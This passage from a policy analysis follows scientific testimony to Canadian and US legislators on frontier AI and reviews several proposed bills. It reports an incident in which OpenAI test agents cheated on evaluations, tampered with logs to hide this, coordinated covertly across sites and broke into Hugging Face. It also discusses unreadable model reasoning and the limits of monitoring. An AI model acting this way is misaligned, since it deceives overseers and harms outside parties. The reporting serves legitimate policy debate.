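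Senator Margo Greenwood raised Hinton's metaphor again with Duvenaud later that morning. He told her that most AI developers planned roughly this, to build systems that love people and then ask those systems what to do, and that the plan was not good enough. On 12 March Senator Dawn Arnold mentioned love, empathy and maternal care to Bengio and asked about the "red lines" he had mentioned. He replied with prohibitions that a drafter could use, including one on AI that can evade human control. Senators remembered the problem because of Hinton's phrase, but it described a research goal, and they had to ask several times before they heard anything they could put in a law.

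Witnesses often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. Hinton said he was not an expert on Hay's worry that an American president could order American companies to hand over Canadian data stored in Montreal, and could not say anything sensible about it. He also did not know whether Canada could block unregulated chatbots at its digital border. Duvenaud recommended a colleague who had worked on the EU's code of practice, and Tessari L'Allié said that data sovereignty was beyond his expertise.

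Hay's question required legal expertise. Geist told the same committee on 6 May that locating data centres in Canada does not solve the problem, and that privacy law must apply to Canadian data and carry real penalties. In March he had told MPs that without such a law, it would make no difference even if the servers were in Gatineau, across the river from Parliament.

Hinton called himself "a complete amateur at policy" when Senator Flordeliz Osler asked where he would start as a legislator. He was more willing to speculate about the veto of SB 1047, a California bill he had supported. He told Senator Rodger Cuzner that Governor Newsom's reasons were not quite clear and that technology companies might have "got to him". An hour later, Cuzner asked Raji the same question. She said that legislators had kept adding to the bill, that its size had worried Newsom, and that he had wanted concrete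 evidence of the risks. Newsom's veto message supports her point about evidence.

Senator Yuen Pau Woo compared AI to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. He told Bengio that banks then had boards and risk committees that supervised products they did not understand. He admitted that he could not assess an AI model himself and asked whether regulators could keep up with the companies. Bengio thought the situation with AI was worse, because even its makers cannot easily predict how it will behave. The chair, Rosemary Moodie, then asked whether the public service had the people to enforce testing rules, and Bengio said no.

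He added that rules would help create the missing expertise. The EU's law had already led new companies to offer risk evaluations, and Canadian graduates who care about safety would have an alternative to working for large American firms. Woo, who knew finance, and Bengio, who knew AI, together identified a practical problem that none of the opening statements had addressed.

In the House committee, Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder summed up Bengio's advice by saying that specialised AI offered economic opportunities and superintelligent AI called for caution. Bengio agreed, but her summary left out the general-purpose chatbots that Canadians already use, which fit neither category and were the subject of most proposals for regulation.

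### The Senate's interim report

The Senate social affairs committee published an interim report in June 2026, after six meetings, 29 witnesses and 28 written submissions. The committee was still waiting for the other committees' conclusions. The fifth of its seven recommendations is that the government "urgently develop and implement" a comprehensive legal framework for AI that includes testing before release, a risk-based approach and an independent regulator, follows the precautionary principle, and modernises existing privacy laws.

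Many of the scientists' requests appear in the recommendation, and the report's endnotes help show how they came to be included. The committee cites Raji and Tessari L'Allié on testing. Hinton had asked for the same testing rule several times, but in the endnote to the recommendation the committee quotes him only on whether it is already too late to act.

Senator Petitclerc asked government officials about the precautionary principle on 25 February and asked Hinton about it the next day. On 12 March she asked Bengio whether Canada risked waiting too long to study AI's effects on children. He answered that the principle might have to apply, and that where scientists are unsure, "we need to be overprotective". The law professor Gideon Christian later recommended a precautionary approach to AI in high-risk settings where errors would further marginalise disadvantaged communities. The committee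 combined these remarks into a principle for regulating AI in general. The idea therefore came partly from a senator and was endorsed by the scientists, but neither witness had explained how a regulator should apply it to a frontier model.

The recommendation also adopts Geist's proposal for privacy reform. He had wanted Parliament to pass that reform first, but the committee made it part of the kind of comprehensive framework he had warned against rushing. The committee also cites Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, in support of the recommendation. Schaan had favoured designing standards with companies over specific legislation with detailed rules, so his evidence supports the recommendation's call for flexibility better than its call for a law.

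None of the report's seven recommendations calls for research on controlling advanced AI, which was Hinton's main request on the existential threat. The closest one supports research on "human-centred" AI, which the report defines as AI that keeps people involved. The report also discusses an alliance of middle powers and lists the same possible partners as Bengio, except for the EU countries, but does not recommend forming one.

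The committee did not say which risks would trigger testing or who would staff the regulator, even though Bengio had told senators that the government lacked the expertise. It asked for a definition of AI in a separate recommendation, on public education. It also wanted a rigorous framework that could adapt quickly, but did not say whether Parliament or officials should make the changes, which MPs had argued about throughout the hearings on Bill C-27. An interim report can leave these questions open, but a government would have to settle them before drafting a bill.

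### Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, six days after the national strategy appeared, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), sponsored by its minister for Canadian identity and culture. The bill would restrict access to social media for people under 16 and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. It would also give chatbot companies new duties, particularly to prevent access to harmful content. The interim report came after both the strategy and the bill, so neither was a response to it, but senators were encouraged that parts of each matched their recommendations.

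| | Recommendation 5 | Bill C-34 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI in general, according to risk | Social media and AI chatbots |
| Main requirements | Testing before release, with enforcement | Duties to prevent access to harmful content; age limits on social media |
| Regulator | Independent authority for the whole AI framework | Digital Safety Commission for online services |
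| Existing laws | Modernised privacy and access to information Acts | Consequential amendments only |

The bill covers the harms that witnesses and legislators could most easily illustrate, such as chatbots that encourage suicide. Hinton's proposed test for that risk would fit within its purpose. The bill would not regulate AI systems generally, and the committee wrote that addressing their other uses and risks "remains critical". A company could satisfy rules on harmful content without checking whether its model would deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer.

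The government had also put chatbots into online safety legislation, against Geist's advice. Whether he was right about privacy depends on how the final text treats conversations with chatbots and whether it requires companies to monitor them. If it does, MPs would have to weigh the privacy of every user against the chance of spotting one who is in danger. Hinton's guess about the number of alarming accounts suggests that monitoring would also produce a great many false alarms.

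Senators declined to comment on the bill in detail because Parliament could still amend it. They hoped to examine it themselves and to question its sponsor and Solomon. They also listed emergency planning for superintelligence as a subject for later hearings, with a final report due by 31 December 2026.

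## The US Congress in 2026

Canada's government introduced one bill dealing with chatbots in 2026. Members of the US Congress introduced, drafted or announced at least seven bills on advanced AI, but Congress passed none of them. Most of the seven followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Before that, the main federal dispute was whether the states should regulate AI.

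### Attempts to block state AI laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress usually does this by setting a national rule in their place. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a national rule. They put the moratorium into a budget bill, which can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that do not really concern the budget from such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal spending. States would have had to comply with it to receive federal broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

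Scientists took part in this debate mostly from outside Congress. Amodei argued in The New York Times that June that a ten-year freeze was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and asked for a federal transparency standard. Two weeks before the vote, the California panel published its final report, which discussed state and federal rules at greater length. The 99 to 1 margin is too wide to credit to either the op-ed or the report.

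President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the same broadband money. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026), Trump wanted a single national framework to keep pace with China. Governors, legislators of both parties and civil society groups objected. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The dispute was mostly about presidential power, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

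The administration also pressured individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that used the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

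Industry argues that Congress should pre-empt state AI laws because companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association's bill count also covers AI of every kind. When Representative Lori Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws that a federal bill would replace, it named those of three states, California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Frontier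 developers therefore have a weaker case against the patchwork of state laws than the association's count suggests.

Trahan, a Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte made the first serious attempt to pair pre-emption with a federal standard. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the pre-emption clause to challenge state laws in court. In the legal commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judged that the clause made it harmful on balance.

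In July, the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower clause that would stop states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53. On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan said she would change the clause to "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws survive. For example, the July clause was meant to block a state from requiring audits every six months if the federal law required them every year. A floor would allow that rule. A floor would be harder to apply to a state law that demanded faster incident reports from fewer companies, because a court or an official would have to decide whether that law was more protective.

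### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to test how well its models can attack computer systems. Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later described what happened to a Senate subcommittee, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). About 1,200 agents began using a common message board, where they traded over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with the logs of their activity. Painter said the break-in was an offshoot of that larger effort.

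Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the agents also took over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups said in September that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told senators that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

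To show Canadian MPs what misalignment looks like, Bengio had to use a staged experiment. The July incident was a real intrusion into a company that had no part in the test. It is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents before releasing them, which supports the witnesses who wanted legal duties to begin during development. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test.

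The incident also weakens the case for relying on test scores. Kokotajlo said the agents had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking results on alignment evaluations. A law that approved models based on those results would have approved this one.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

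### Warnings and a private briefing

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

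Coxon's warning was evidence of what insiders believe. Giving up his shares made his sincerity more credible, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member supported a special committee on AI because having their own staff learn the subject in depth would be "a waste." A scientist is unlikely to change such an office's view in one meeting.

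Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The companies' advice to legislators has been less consistent. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

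Amodei's own outline of 30 November was stricter. It included risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. It also raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Legislators could reasonably ask which of the two documents the company's lobbyists would defend.

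Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. No AI company was on the programme, whereas at least a dozen technology executives had attended Chuck Schumer's first forum in 2023. Sanders had already announced on 3 September, with Representative Greg Casar, that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the speakers were there more to inform or persuade his colleagues than to help him choose a policy. All three were on the worried side of the scientific argument, so the senators would have heard that side's evidence first-hand with no one there to dispute it.

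### The hearing of 30 September

Josh Hawley, who had worked with Blumenthal on the 2023 framework, now chaired a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. He called a hearing on rogue AI agents. Altman declined an invitation. Painter gave the facts of the break-in, and the other witnesses argued about how to respond.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment. He also wanted people to remain able to inspect a model's reasoning, since the steps it works through to reach an answer may reveal a plan to deceive. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from reasoning in a form that people could not interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model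 reason partly in something other than English.

Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution and that training another model to translate unreadable reasoning would be brittle, so his third recommendation is the hardest to turn into a statute. A law could still require developers to report when a model's reasoning stops being readable. An evaluator can check for this without knowing how to fix it.

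Kokotajlo told the senators there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He recommended far more transparency and wanted the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing on AI research and development, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research.

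One advantage of this proposal is that officials can measure computing more easily than danger. But its categories are hard to separate, because safety research is also AI research, and an experiment that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more capable. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to relabel their work. Kokotajlo suggested separately checking whether companies were slowing down by looking for a visible slowdown in progress towards automated AI research.

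Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, focused on legal liability after harm occurs. Injured parties can already sue for negligence or under product liability law, he said, but court decisions would be confusing and a clear statute would be better. Criminal law is a poor fit because it usually requires proof of intent. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

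Strict liability avoids the problem that worried SB 1047's critics, because a jury would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field without settled practice. But Ohm's version might not have covered the incident that prompted the hearing, because nobody was reported hurt and a site hosting AI models probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure. Hawley's own rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", was broader.

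Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos gave more practical advice. He said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but had not produced new kinds of attack. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He asked for updated laws on sharing information about threats and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. His advice would be worth following whichever scientists are right about superintelligence.

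### Who advises Congress now

In the 2023 and 2024 hearings, eight of the 21 witnesses were technology executives. Of the five at the September hearing, two led organisations that evaluate models, one had left OpenAI, one taught law and one came from a cybersecurity firm. None worked for an AI developer or as a university computer scientist. The change is partly because professors can study published models, but some of the evidence now comes from systems running inside AI companies, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

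Outside evaluators see that evidence only when a company lets them. OpenAI let METR spend six days on its premises and investigate one of the incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Evaluators that depend on invitations have a reason to be tactful. Painter's testimony embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that METR did not hold back in this case, but outsiders cannot tell what other companies have declined to show METR. Former employees can speak more freely, but their inside knowledge goes out of date quickly.

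These advisers also have interests in the outcome. Several of the bills would make evaluations compulsory, and METR and Apollo would be natural candidates to do them. LawZero would similarly gain from strict safety rules in Canada. The 2023 dispute over fellows funded by Open Philanthropy is a reason to ask each organisation who pays for its research and to include the answers in the hearing record, though those answers would not make Painter's figures wrong.

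Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside evaluators who find a problem cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. In a paper, she and her co-authors warn of capture and note that industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The September hearing had the same gap, since it was about rogue agents and no witness came from a civil rights group.

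### The FRONTIER Act

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply in two tiers, based on the previous three years:

| Developer's revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit |
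| Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay the auditor's fee. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations, which would have to prove their independence from the industry. An organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, it would keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so evaluators would have a reason to put problems in writing.

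The verification organisations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. Suppose a model promises $10 billion in benefits and might cause a $100 billion disaster. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $1 billion and approve the model, while one who puts it at 20 per cent would expect a loss of $20 billion and reject it. Experts' estimates differ by more than that, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results. The bill makes part of its legal standard the kind of estimate that Aidan Gomez dismissed as a gut feeling.

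A simpler flaw is that the under secretary, who must review the threshold every two years, may only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More than four months after the sponsors introduced the bill, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, called the bill a positive step because it recognises that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). OpenAI also supports the bill. Obernolte does not sponsor Trahan's November revision, but Trahan has said the two are still talking.

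### Stricter bills and an unfinished one

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. He had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and that independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions. His bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that Bengio, Russell and Altman recommended in 2023.

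Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Beyer said they were still asking experts and safety leaders for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Scientists can therefore still influence the wording, which they could rarely do with Canada's Bill C-27 by the time they testified.

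Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under that bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developers used them internally or released them, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organisations. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would fit the Hugging Face case better than Ohm's narrower rule.

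The draft is also the first of these bills to deal with the pace of development. CAISI, the government's testing institute, could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to build a model. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo asked for a cut in one particular input, whereas the draft would leave the choice of measure to CAISI. The unsettled argument over computing, perplexity and capability tests would therefore move from Congress to the agency.

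The fourth proposal is a bill that the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, has been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. WLRN described it in September as a revival of an earlier AI safety bill. In 2023 the two senators sponsored a bill under which companies would have certified that their riskiest systems met federal standards. In October a deal on the new version still appeared far off, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

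| Bill | Independent evaluation throughout development (Hobbhahn) | More transparency (Kokotajlo) | Less computing for automated AI research (Kokotajlo) | Strict liability for serious harm (Ohm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No limit | Penalties for breaking the rules |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers; approval before release | Not a main feature | No limit | Not a main feature |
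| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal use | Safety frameworks, incident reports | CAISI could set limits | Developers liable for models' unintended actions |
| Thune–Klobuchar | No deal by October | No deal by October | No deal by October | No deal by October |

None of these bills focuses on Hobbhahn's request that people remain able to read a model's reasoning. The closest provision is the SAFE AI draft's power over human oversight.

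Some bills address only one part of the problem. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). SB 1047 included a similar requirement. A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it, and the agents in July tried to hide what they were doing. Hawley's 2025 bill would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes.

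### China and the case against rushing

Senators at the September hearing raised competition with China more than any other objection. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down alone could put the United States at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards, and did not believe China would pause if the United States did. Amodei partly agrees. He wants to slow down but opposes a full pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

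Gallego doubted the premise, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He has a good point about safety rules, since Beijing has its own reasons to want agents that obey. His point is weaker on speed, because a government can forbid unruly chatbots at home and still race to build better military or scientific systems. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would fall about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work closely. This suggests that slower frontier development in the US would also slow China somewhat, though the gap might still shrink.

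The objection applies to some bills more than others. Audits and incident reports take a company with billions in revenue very little time. Limits on the growth of capabilities are meant to slow companies down, so their supporters have to answer Ernst, either by proposing an agreement with China or by arguing that an uncontrolled system is worse than a smaller lead.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before its election break, and a bill written that week would have been poor. Moran, who co-sponsored the shutdown bill, also asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Experience with SB 53 supports their caution, because the law set a fixed computing threshold that most of one leading company's models now fall below. But Congress had been hearing from scientists about frontier AI since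 2023, and by September 2026 Johnson had shown no sign of planning a broader AI bill for later.

On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer, from critics of licensing, is that established firms may want rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. That is a reason to examine what each company proposes, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

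The White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, sooner than any of the bills could require it. Schiff replied that profit and competition make such promises hard to keep, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that doesn't, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Bengio had made the same argument to MPs in Ottawa in 2024.

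### What Congress has passed

By early December 2026, none of the frontier AI bills had become law. That summer the House Science Committee approved parts of the June package on subjects such as federal research, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

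Congress has legislated on matters peripheral to frontier AI regulation. The defence act it passed in December 2025 has provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. On 1 December 2026 the House gave final approval to a law that speeds up environmental permits but does not address the safety of AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive overhaul in decades. As introduced, the bill also directed the federal energy regulator to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

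Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoes it, they will need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. With every member voting, that means winning over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Democrats have not settled which committee would handle such a bill. Gallego and Lieu want a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

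Time is the other constraint, because most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, its limits on automated AI research could apply from about July 2028, six months before the date to which Kokotajlo gave even odds. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks automated research could begin as early as the summer of 2027, and argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could act before Congress does. The state legislature returns on 7 December to consider recommendations that would let California order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the computing power a company uses for automated AI research.
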